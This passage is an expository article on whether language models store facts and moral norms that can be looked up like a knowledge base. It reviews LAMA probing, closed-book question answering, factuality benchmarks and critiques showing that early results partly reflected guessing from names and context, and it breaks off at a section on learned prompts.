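# Whether language models store facts and moral norms that can be looked up as in a knowledge base

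## What storing and looking up knowledge would mean for a language model

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to appear in a text. These programs underlie chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and people now ask them questions they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia or a database. The comparison with a database became a research topic in 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues) proposed that a model trained only to predict words might serve as a store of facts. Two years later, another group extended the proposal to social norms. Both proposals depend on what it means for a model to store something and for a user to look it up.

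### From text to word probabilities

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "so long and thanks for", the word "all" is probable and "of" is not. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) add in their standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that the model actually assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common English word is usually a single token.

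Suppose a user types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" The program splits the question into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often 768 or 1,024 of them. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, which produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. "Charles" should rank high. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. If it picked "Charles", "Darwin" becomes likely. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer, without consulting a list of books and authors at any step.

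A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers its layers use to process text. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model answers. Large models have billions or even trillions of them. A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model holds for each token at each layer while it processes a particular text. Hidden states are discarded when the computation ends, so if a model has stored a fact, the fact must be in the weights. If the model uses the fact, some trace of it should appear in the hidden states.

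*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the computation in two lines. Layer number ℓ takes the hidden state from the layer below and adds two terms to it:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{FFN}}$$

The attention term (MHA) brings in information from other positions in the text, for instance from "Species" to the place where the answer will begin. The feed-forward term (FFN) works on the hidden state at one position alone. After the last layer, L, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities:

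$$P(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}\big(W \cdot N(h_L)\big)$$

Here N rescales the hidden state, the matrix W turns it into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Every token therefore receives some probability, so the formula ranks candidate answers even when the question has no right answer.

Models of the GPT family work from left to right in this way. BERT, the Google model at the centre of the early debate, was trained to fill in blanks. The training program picked 15% of the tokens in a passage at random, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and adjusted the weights to make the original tokens more probable. Jurafsky and Martin stress that such a model uses the words on both sides of the blank and that people do not use it to write running text. A sentence with a blank to fill, such as "Dante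 was born in ___", is called a cloze query. The blank can be anywhere in the sentence for BERT but must be at the end for a GPT model. Each blank also holds only one token, so an answer like "Virginia Woolf" does not fit.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts missing or next words across an enormous body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights after each prediction. Facts can enter the weights this way. A model that gets better at completing "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has learned something about Virginia Woolf. Jurafsky and Martin pair this example with "The professor said that", which many texts continue with "he". The training procedure treats both completions alike, without labeling one as a fact and the other as a habit of writers.

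Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer requests. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced a similar request about gravity. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses. Later stages reward responses that people prefer and answers that a program can check. Some of this material deals with morals directly, for example by pairing an illegal or immoral request with a refusal. An instruction-tuned model's answer to a moral question may therefore come from what its developers taught it after pretraining, whereas a base model's answer can come only from its pretraining text. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call thinking.

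### What a knowledge base offers its user

A knowledge base stores facts in a fixed form. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, define one as a set of entities E, a set of relation types R, and a set of triples (s, r, o), where the subject s and object o come from E and the relation r comes from R. For example, the fact that Dante was born in Florence becomes (Dante, born in, Florence). The best-known public knowledge base is Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia that anyone can edit. Most large knowledge bases also have a schema, which specifies in advance the kinds of entities and relations that may occur.

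A user who wants Dante's birthplace submits the pattern (Dante, born in, X) and gets back the value of X. Users can also ask for every entry that fits a pattern, such as all winners of the Turing Award. If the knowledge base has no matching entry, it returns nothing. An editor can correct one triple without changing the others. Entries commonly include a reference, so a reader can trace a claim to its source.

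Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, went through these operations with GPT-3, one of the largest models of its day, and argued that a model offers none of them in the sense that a knowledge base does. GPT-3 predicted London as Alan Turing's birthplace with 83% confidence, but this does not show whether the model contains such an entry. To list Turing Award winners, a user would have to read far down the model's ranked predictions, where right and wrong names are mixed, with no rule for where to stop. GPT-3 also completed "Alan Turing died in the town of" with "Warrington" (the right answer is Wilmslow). There was no entry for an editor to correct, and the output did not show where the error came from. Razniewski and colleagues could only guess that it came from reports of a memorial plaque at 2 Warrington Crescent, near Turing's birthplace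 in London.

A knowledge base and a language model differ most when the correct response is no answer. Alan Turing never married, and Wikidata records this explicitly as (Alan Turing, spouse, no value). GPT-3 continued the phrase "Alan Turing married" with an invented wife. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) says that a model will always "guess", even about things it never learned. Current instruction-tuned models can write that Turing had no wife, or that they do not know. But that reply is also a probable string of words, and it takes testing to find out whether a model produces it when, and only when, the information is missing.

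A triple missing from a knowledge base may mean that the fact does not hold or that nobody has entered it. In 2021, for example, Wikidata listed only French citizenship for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is also American. Knowledge base schemas also leave out whole classes of fact, such as who worked with whom, whereas GPT-3 could correctly name several of Turing's colleagues. Language models can also be questioned in ordinary language, while a conventional database requires queries in a formal language such as SQL or SPARQL. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, count this difference among the main reasons for using a model as a knowledge base.

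Researchers do not agree on which of these abilities a model must have to count as a knowledge base. *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024) cites five requirements from AlKhamissi and colleagues: access to the knowledge, the ability to edit it, consistency across rewordings, reasoning over stored knowledge, and explainability. Reasoning goes beyond what a bare list of triples provides, and the five requirements do not include enumerating the contents. Safavi and Koutra observed in 2021 that studies set different standards for what a model should "know" and so reached different conclusions.

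### In the weights, on request, or like a database entry

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if one separates three questions about any given fact: whether the weights contain it, whether the model produces it when asked, and whether it behaves like a database entry.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses "encoded" for information that is in a model's weights and "recall" for access to that information. Its example is the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, to which the answer is Oasis. A model that fails to answer correctly may never have learned this fact, or it may have learned it in the opposite direction, so that it can name the venue when asked about Oasis but not the band when asked about the venue. A score that only counts right and wrong answers does not distinguish between these two failures.

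Their definitions make the difference testable from the outside. They put each question q to the model several times, and let g(q) be the share of correct answers among those that are clearly correct or incorrect. A model encodes a fact f if

$$\exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f : \; g(q) > 0.5$$

where the set $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains two tasks that recreate the setting in which the model probably met the fact. In one of them the model receives the source text up to the word in question and has to continue it; in the other a direct question replaces the last sentence. A model knows the fact if

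$$\forall q \in Q_f : \; g(q) > 0.5$$

where $Q_f$ contains four ordinary questions, two in each direction and in different wordings. One success is enough for encoding, since the information must have come from somewhere, but knowing requires success every time.

A right answer does not prove that a model has stored the fact, because the model can also deduce it or guess well. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch thinking off when they test for encoding, and they choose facts that the preceding text does not reveal. This makes deduction and guessing less likely but does not rule them out. Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model could fill in the blank in a sentence expressing it. Logically, this criterion is closer to Calderon and colleagues' test for encoding than to their test for knowing, because a single sentence can settle whether the model passes.

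Neither definition addresses whether a model can be used like a database. A model could answer all four questions about Oasis correctly and still give its user no way to list everything it holds about the Boardwalk, correct one item without changing others, or find out which document an answer came from.

### Looking inside

Researchers who have access to a model's weights can also look for information in its hidden states. A hidden state is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property increases, such as how positive a sentence is. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives a classic example that uses lists of numbers representing single words. Subtracting the list for "Spain" from the list for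 "Madrid" and adding the list for "France" gives a result close to the list for "Paris". The difference between "Madrid" and "Spain" acts as a direction for "capital of".

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's hidden states. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects the hidden states for many positive and many negative sentences, fits a flat boundary between the two groups, and checks whether it also separates new sentences. A high score shows that the hidden states carry the information, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also have learned the task from its own training examples. One safeguard is to train a second probe on scrambled labels and compare the two scores.

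Steering tests for use. The researcher changes a hidden state x along a direction u while the model is running,

$$x' = x - \alpha u$$

with α setting the size of the push, and watches the output. If u really is the direction of positive sentiment and the model relies on it, the text should turn negative. A change in the predicted sense is evidence that the direction plays a causal part, which a probe alone cannot supply.

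### What philosophers ask for beyond a correct answer

In epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge, storing a correct sentence does not amount to knowing it, so an encyclopedia does not know the facts it contains. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions of knowledge from the philosophical literature and worked out what each would require of a language model.

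The simplest of these definitions is that knowledge is true belief, so it depends mostly on what counts as belief. Fierro and colleagues say that a model believes a proposition if it assigns the proposition high confidence relative to the alternatives. For knowledge, they also require that the model believe everything that follows from the proposition and nothing that contradicts it. The small model they tested agreed that platypuses are mammals and that platypuses lay eggs, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so by this definition the model does not know that they are. This standard is severe, since many people would give the same three answers and few of us would say that they don't know what a platypus is. A more pragmatic definition, derived from J. L. Austin, requires only that the belief lead to correct predictions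 on relevant matters most of the time, and the model meets it.

The traditional definition of knowledge also requires justification. A lucky guess may be true and confidently held, but the guesser has no grounds for it. For a model, grounds might be a training document that states the fact or a chain of reasoning whose steps are correct. A justified belief can still be true by luck. Someone who mistakes a dog for a sheep may conclude that there is a sheep in the field, and be right only because a real one is hidden from view. Virtue epistemologists respond that the belief must be true because the believer was aiming at the truth. Fierro and colleagues adapt this to models by requiring that truthfulness alone cause the model's belief, and concede that nobody yet knows how to test for it.

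Their remaining definition comes closest to the knowledge-base picture. It counts a proposition as known if the model's "knowledge bank" includes it. They derive it from Timothy Williamson, but rather loosely, since he argues that knowledge cannot be broken down into belief plus further ingredients. Respondents to their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, liked this definition least, and 84% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists disagreed with it. When asked whether language models know anything at present, 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said yes.

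A confident answer may also not be enough for belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that anyone who ascribes beliefs to a model should look for accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Steering is relevant to the last condition, which requires that the supposed belief affect the model's behaviour.

### What people hold to be wrong and what is wrong

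With moral norms, the word "true" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a group accepts the norm or that the norm is correct. An anthropologist can know that a community forbids eating pork without thinking it wrong to eat pork. This is descriptive norm knowledge, which is knowledge of what a group regards as right or wrong. It concerns ordinary facts that a survey can check. Knowing that something is wrong is different. Many ancient Romans accepted slavery, and a record of their opinions could be entirely accurate even though slavery was wrong.

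A model could easily gain descriptive knowledge of morality from pretraining, since people write a great deal about what they condemn. Whether text can also teach a model what is actually wrong depends on questions that philosophers have not settled. Some deny that there are moral truths, in which case neither people nor models can know any. Philosophers who accept moral truths disagree about whether a person can learn them by taking someone else's word for them.

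A cloze query does not distinguish a moral claim from a report of people's opinions. If a model completes "Lying to a friend is ___" with "wrong", it may be reproducing what people commonly write, but the sentence is still a moral claim. A knowledge base of opinions would have to be more explicit, because a triple needs a subject. Whoever enters (___, condemns, lying to a friend) has to say who condemns it.

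## The case that facts can be read out of a model

Building a database from text takes several programs run in sequence. One finds the names in each sentence, another works out which names and pronouns refer to the same thing, a third matches them with database entries, and a fourth classifies the relation the sentence expresses. Several of these programs need examples that people have labelled, and errors at one stage carry over into the next. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni and colleagues asked whether a pretrained language model, without further training, already contained the facts that this process yields.

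### The LAMA test

The LAMA test (LAnguage Model Analysis) turns facts from four sources into fill-in-the-blank (cloze) queries. It takes 5,527 birthplaces, birth dates and places of death from Google-RE, a set of facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. T-REx supplies 34,039 Wikidata triples covering 41 relations, such as a country's official language or a footballer's position. ConceptNet supplies 11,458 common-sense facts, such as that birds have feathers. SQuAD is a collection of reading questions about Wikipedia articles, and LAMA uses 305 that make sense without the article.

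Each relation in Google-RE and T-REx had one handwritten template, such as "[S] was born in [O]", with the subject filled in and the object left blank. The ConceptNet prompts were existing sentences that expressed the fact, with the object blanked out. The SQuAD prompts were individually reworded questions, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

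All answers are single tokens, because generating longer ones would have required further choices that could have affected the scores. Vocabulary size mattered too, since ranking the right word first is harder among 800,000 candidates than among 30,000. The researchers therefore had every model rank the same set of about 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" tested six models: two sizes of BERT, two versions of the older model ELMo, and two left-to-right models, Transformer-XL and fairseq-fconv. BERT-large was the largest, with 340 million weights. Its training text included the English Wikipedia, which probably contained many of the tested facts.

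The main measure is precision at k, or P@k. A query scores 1 if the right answer is among the model's k highest-ranked words and 0 if it is not. The researchers averaged these scores within each relation and then across relations:

$$\text{P@}k = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|F_r|} \sum_{f \in F_r} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}(o_f) \le k\big]$$

Here R is the set of relations, F_r the set of facts with relation r, and o_f the right answer for fact f. A relation with 100 facts counts as much as one with 1,000.

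The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, for instance, was born in Florence. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", BERT-large ranked Rome first and Florence second, with log probabilities that both round to −1.8. If these are natural logarithms, Rome and Florence each received about 17%, Naples 15%, Milan 9% and Bologna 8%. The query scores 0 at P@1 and 1 at P@10. "Adolphe Adam died in ___" scores 1 on both, because BERT-large ranked the correct answer, Paris, first, with about 61% to 3% for the runner-up, London.

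P@1 treats Conti's narrow miss like a complete failure. It can also reject answers over small differences in word form or spelling. BERT-large completed "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" with "dogs" where the answer key had "dog", and it assigned the Australian politician Gordon Scholes to the "Labour" party, which spells its name "Labor".

### BERT against an extracted database

For comparison, the researchers built a database with an existing relation extractor, a program that reads a sentence and outputs triples. They gave it a good deal of help, including the Wikipedia sentences known to express the test facts. In one version, an oracle, a component with access to the right answers, matched names to entries. If the extractor found any relation of the right type in a sentence, the oracle attached it to the correct subject and object, so the extractor could get credit for Conti's birthplace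 even if it had picked out the wrong person and the wrong city. Another version had to match names by exact spelling.

A simpler baseline ignores the subject, and its top-ranked answer is always the most common one for the relation in the test data. The table gives the P@1 scores in percent.

| Source | Facts | Most common answer | Extractor, exact spelling | Extractor, oracle | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
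| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| T-REx, all | 34,039 | 22.0 | 6.1 | 33.8 | 32.3 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 937 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 20,006 | 23.9 | 5.4 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 13,096 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 36.7 | 24.3 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | – | – | 19.2 |

BERT-large beat the oracle version on Google-RE and came within two points of it on T-REx. The researchers suspected BERT had an advantage because it had processed more text, so they gave the extractor another 103 million words of Wikipedia, but this made no significant difference. They concluded that models trained on ever more text might one day replace databases extracted from text.

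The comparison is between a language model and automatic extraction, and each was right only about a third of the time on T-REx. A database that people maintain would do far better. Wikidata would score 100% because the T-REx answers come from it.

The T-REx average also combines very different scores. The score was 74.5% on one-to-one relations, such as that between a country and its capital, but there were only two such relations. In many-to-many relations, a subject can have several correct objects, and an object several subjects. For "Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___", the answer key listed Uganda, but BERT-large ranked India slightly higher, although Kenya has relations with both. The researchers tried to correct for this by removing other correct answers from the ranking, but they could remove only those listed in the data. Even with this correction, BERT-large scored 24.3%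 on these relations, barely above the 22.0% obtained by ignoring the subject.

On SQuAD, BERT-large's first choice was correct 17.4% of the time, against 37.5% for DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia for relevant articles and picks an answer out of them. The gap narrowed to 57.1% against 63.5% when the right answer could be anywhere in the top ten (P@10). On T-REx, the right answer was among BERT-large's top ten in about 60% of cases and among its top hundred in about 80%. Another program might be able to use such a shortlist, but a person looking up a birthplace needs to know which of the ten cities is right. BERT-large's confidence was some help, since the higher the probability of its first choice, the more often that choice was correct.

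### Why the scores might be too low

Petroni and colleagues argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows. They had found that some relations did better with another template and some did worse. Write c(f, t) = 1 if the model completes fact f correctly under template t, and 0 otherwise. For n facts, a chosen template t₀ and the set T of all possible templates,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{f} c(f, t_0) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f} \max_{t \in T} c(f, t)$$

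A model may fail to give a fact under one wording but give it under another. The researchers compared this with a database whose relation is named "works-for". A user who queries "is-working-for" gets nothing, even though the database contains the facts.

The inequality is beyond dispute, but it bounds the number of facts that a model can complete under some wording. This is also a bound on the number of facts the model knows only if its correct completions are not guesses. The analogy also has a weakness, because a database comes with a list of its relation names, but nobody has a list of the wordings that work for BERT. Other researchers soon began to search for better wordings automatically.

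A follow-up paper, *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), gives some idea of how much the test format lowers scores. It used the same queries but put the Wikipedia passage that accompanies each fact in front of them. BERT-large's score on birth dates rose from 1.4% to 98.1%, so the template was evidently clear enough, and BERT-large could hardly ever supply the date without the passage. Averaged over Google-RE, T-REx and SQuAD, however, the score rose only from 30.5% to 63.6%. BERT-large still missed more than a third of the answers even though the passage often contained them, so the format must also account for some of its failures without a passage.

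The average was 42.8% with a paragraph that a search program had found. By now, Petroni and colleagues had become more doubtful about relying on the weights alone. They thought a fixed number of weights was unlikely to reliably store and retrieve the millions of documents and facts in Wikipedia.

### Why the scores might be too high

Petroni and colleagues cautioned in 2019 that BERT-large could have beaten the extractor on Google-RE without understanding the sentences in its training text. It might have learned which subjects and objects tend to occur together. If Conti's name often appears near "Florence", a model can learn to produce "Florence" after "Conti" without representing that he was born there rather than worked or died there.

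Two of the paper's own observations raise the possibility that some of BERT-large's right answers were educated guesses. The model did better on objects that its training text mentioned often, but how often the text mentioned the subject made no such difference. When it was wrong, it still usually named something of the right type, such as a city for a birthplace.

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" also tested how much the wording mattered. It took up to 100 facts per relation and, for each fact, blanked out the object in ten different Wikipedia sentences. Both BERT models ranked the right answer near the top fairly consistently, but they had trained on Wikipedia and may have seen those sentences. The original ELMo had not trained on Wikipedia and still came surprisingly close to them, so memory for particular sentences cannot be the whole explanation.

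More recent evidence shows that LAMA answers depend on training text about particular people and places. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with models pretrained on text with entity names anonymised. A three-billion-weight model answered 40.3% of the LAMA questions correctly after ordinary pretraining and 3.8% after pretraining on anonymised text. General skill with language is therefore not enough to do well on LAMA. But anonymising the text removes both stored facts and loose associations between names, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two an ordinary model relies on.

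### Closed-book answering and model size

In LAMA, the model fills in one missing token in a sentence that a researcher has prepared. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, instead used questions that people ask and allowed answers of any length. They took T5, a Google model that had learned to fill in missing stretches of text, and trained it further on pairs of questions and answers. T5 then had to answer new questions without documents or search. They called this closed-book question answering, after exams in which students may not bring their notes.

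The questions came from web searches (Natural Questions and WebQuestions) and from quiz leagues (TriviaQA). Scores rose with model size on all three datasets. On the TriviaQA test set, T5 scored 29.1% with 220 million weights, 35.9% with 770 million, 43.4% with three billion and 50.1% with 11 billion. Pretraining for some versions of T5 had included reading comprehension tasks, so the researchers repeated the experiment with versions pretrained only on unlabelled text and got much the same pattern.

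Further training on Wikipedia sentences with only names or dates blanked out also improved accuracy. The best model then scored 61.6% on TriviaQA and 42.8% on WebQuestions, slightly above the 42.4% of the best system that could search for its answers. On Natural Questions it scored 35.2%, still behind the best search system's 41.5%.

Automatic scoring again understated the results. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers that the program had marked wrong and agreed with it on only 62%. In 20 cases the model had phrased the answer differently, as when it gave an actress's full name. In another 20 the answer key was incomplete, and 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. Correcting for these problems raised the score on Natural Questions to 57.8%.

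The same researchers conceded the shortcomings that Razniewski and colleagues later described in GPT-3: missing sources, invented answers and no direct way to correct a fact. They added that pretraining did not guarantee that a model would learn any particular fact. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reported that closed-book questions from SQuAD were still hard for BART, a model of similar design, which had trouble both remembering details and answering questions about the details it did remember.

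The link with size has held over a much wider range of sizes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The answers are facts that a model cannot work out, such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights, which accounted for 91% of the variation between models. Among large models that use only part of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used per token, as one would expect if facts occupy space across the whole network.

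Li explains the pattern by a limit on storage. If a founding year could be any of about 500, recording it takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, and earlier experiments put a model's capacity at roughly two to four bits per weight. Better training can teach a small model to reason like an older, larger one, but it cannot reduce the number of bits needed to record the year. Newer models did not recall detectably more of these facts than older models of the same size. This is good evidence that the facts are stored, because if models were guessing or reasoning their way to the answers, newer ones should have improved at this as they did at other skills. However, the relation with size is partly a result of how Li selected the questions, since he discarded those that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

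How often the training text covers a topic matters too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the titles, authors, years and other details against library databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which had between one billion and 405 billion weights, they fitted the formula

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha \log_{10} P + \beta \log_{10} S + \gamma)$$

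where P is the number of weights and S the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how much the model read about it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the data. The two quantities explained 60% of the variation in quality. The curve is a poor fit with the picture of a database, in which an entry is equally easy to retrieve whether one document mentions it or a million do. As Smith and colleagues picture it, facts in a network overlap, and the model recalls a fact when its signal, strengthened by repetition, stands out from the interference of the rest.

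### Closed-book scores in 2026

By 2024, models had become so good at TriviaQA and Natural Questions that the tests no longer separated them. OpenAI replaced them with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude models scored below 50% on it. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) removed near-duplicates (119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded), corrected wrong answers and kept 1,000 of the harder questions. One of these is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 basketball season (25).

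Gemini 2.5 Pro led their ranking with 55.3% correct, and GPT-5 got 50.9%. Models scored nearly 100% when they could use search, so the questions are answerable and the shortfall lies in what models can produce from their weights. By December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) had reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Such scores also depend on how willing a model is to answer. In the ranking by Haas and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 got 19.2% of the questions right, but it attempted just over a third of them and was right on 54.1% of those, about the same rate as GPT-5. The research institute Epoch AI also runs the test, and its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has therefore told models that there is no penalty for a wrong guess. This makes the comparison fairer as a measure of what models can produce,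 but it also gives them credit for lucky guesses, which make LAMA hard to interpret too.

A newer test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), scores accuracy and restraint separately. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The researchers' employer, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, keeps a running table of results. Gemini 3 Pro led an earlier ranking with 56% correct, and Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67%. In October 2026 the firm dropped the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 nevertheless answers 79% correctly on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

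The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

A model that gave no answer when it lacked a fact, as a database does, would have a rate of zero. Two Gemini 4 models come close, at 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% on the earlier version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the improvement had not reduced its accuracy. Developers can therefore largely train a model out of always guessing, although the most accurate model, Fable 5.2, is not the one that guesses least. Its net score, which rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, is 67. If that score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to about 12%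 of all questions, which is more than half of those it fails to get right.

These results are stronger evidence than LAMA's because the answers are harder to guess. A model that recognises an Italian name has a fair chance of guessing the right city, but it could not infer 25 games from the name Matija Radović. The scores also do not seem to come from memorising published test questions. When Artificial Analysis compared its public questions with those it keeps private, the net scores of 86 models differed by an average of only 0.2 points. However, Fable 5.2 reached its 79% at its highest effort setting, and a model that thinks at length before answering may work some answers out instead of recalling them.

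Models still struggle with questions that have several correct answers, as BERT did. *ListQA* (2026) asks models for whole lists of facts, then repeats the test with the source page supplied. Every model improved greatly with the page, far more than with thinking. The main obstacle for the strongest models was therefore accessing the facts, while smaller models also had trouble organizing the facts they were given.

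All these tests cover only what their designers thought to ask about. *Beyond Questions* (2026) therefore prompts models to output all the information they have about each of 10,000 people, places and other entities, and checks the resulting statements against reference texts.

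## The case that the first results were educated guesses

The five birthplaces that BERT-large ranked most likely for the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were all large Italian cities, which anyone could guess from his name alone. Between 2019 and 2021, several research groups tested whether the LAMA scores came from this kind of guessing rather than from stored facts. Most changed the questions so that guessing and recall would produce different answers.

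### Guessing from names

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais. This answer is less impressive because the model also gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It assigned Spanish to Sylvia Lopez, English to Annick Alane and Albanian to Orane Demazis, all of them French-speaking actors.

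To measure how much names helped, the researchers first deleted every LAMA question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removed 12% of the questions overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. They then used BERT to find personal names that hint at the answer. For Jean Marais, they had it complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___" and the same sentence with "Marais". If French was among the top three answers for either name, they dropped the question. This step removed more than half of the questions about people's languages and nationalities. The remaining set is called LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

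BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first step and to 23.0% after the second. BERT-base's fell from 29.2% to 20.2% after both. Poerner and colleagues also tested BERT-base with each name replaced by a list of numbers representing that person or thing, derived from Wikipedia's text and links. Without the spelling of the name to use, BERT-base scored almost the same on the full test (29.1%) and LAMA-UHN (28.2%). The remaining questions were therefore harder mainly for a model that relied on names, rather than for every model.

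Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, compared BERT-base with a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common answer. On the Wikidata part of LAMA-UHN, BERT-base scored 21.8% with LAMA's own templates, while the baseline scored 23.8%.

However, the filter deletes a question when the model associates "Jean" with French, even if the model has also stored the fact that Jean Marais spoke French. The fall in the score therefore shows that names help, but not how many of the deleted answers were guesses.

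### Negation and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences. BERT-large's first choice was "fly" for both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", with a slightly higher probability for the second. For Wikidata relations in which each subject has one right answer, inserting "not" left the first choice unchanged in 45% of cases. Replacing the subject usually changed the ranking of answers more than inserting "not" did. Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models' predictions were mostly words that tend to occur with the subject, such as "religious" with "Quran", and did not take the negation into account.

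The test is not entirely fair, because a negated sentence with a blank hardly has a right answer. There are thousands of cities where the writer Anatoly Alexine was not born, and nothing in the sentence favours any of them. Such sentences are also rare in ordinary text. Kassner and Schütze therefore trained a new BERT model on artificial text with as many negative sentences as positive ones, of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad". The model completed about 90% of the sentences from its training text correctly but only about 20% of new ones. When they trained it further to label sentences true or false, it got every new sentence right. So a network of this kind can learn what "not" does, but it did not learn this by filling in blanks.

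Their other experiment used priming, an idea from psychology in which one word influences the response to the next. They took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a wrong word in front. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", it answered "talk". Given "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", it changed its answer from Moscow to Kiev, with near certainty. The table shows the percentage of its correct answers that BERT-large got wrong after priming.

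| Words in front of the question | Birthplaces | Wikidata relations with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A random wrong answer | 11.7 | 22.1 |
| A wrong answer that BERT-large had ranked highly | 99.5 | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 98.4 | 41.2 |

The most damaging words were those that BERT-large already rated as likely, so the test targets the model's weak spots. And in predicting text, "Kiev?" at the beginning is a valid sign that Kiev will come up again. But critics see this dependence on earlier words as evidence that the models were not looking up facts, because a database would return Moscow regardless of what the user had typed beforehand, and so would a person who knew the answer. Kassner and Schütze described the models' method as closer to "relatively shallow pattern matching" than to recall.

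In *BERT-kNN* (2020), the same two researchers combined BERT with a search through Wikipedia and gained about ten points on LAMA. BERT was trained on Wikipedia but could not produce many of the facts that the search found, and they took this as a sign that its knowledge was "mainly based on guessing". The result doesn't establish that, because BERT could fail to recall some facts and still have stored others.

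### Prompts that learn the answers

Meanwhile, other researchers followed up Petroni and colleagues' suggestion that poorly worded templates were keeping models from producing facts they had stored. They looked for better prompts. A prompt is the text given to a model, in this case the words around the subject and the blank.

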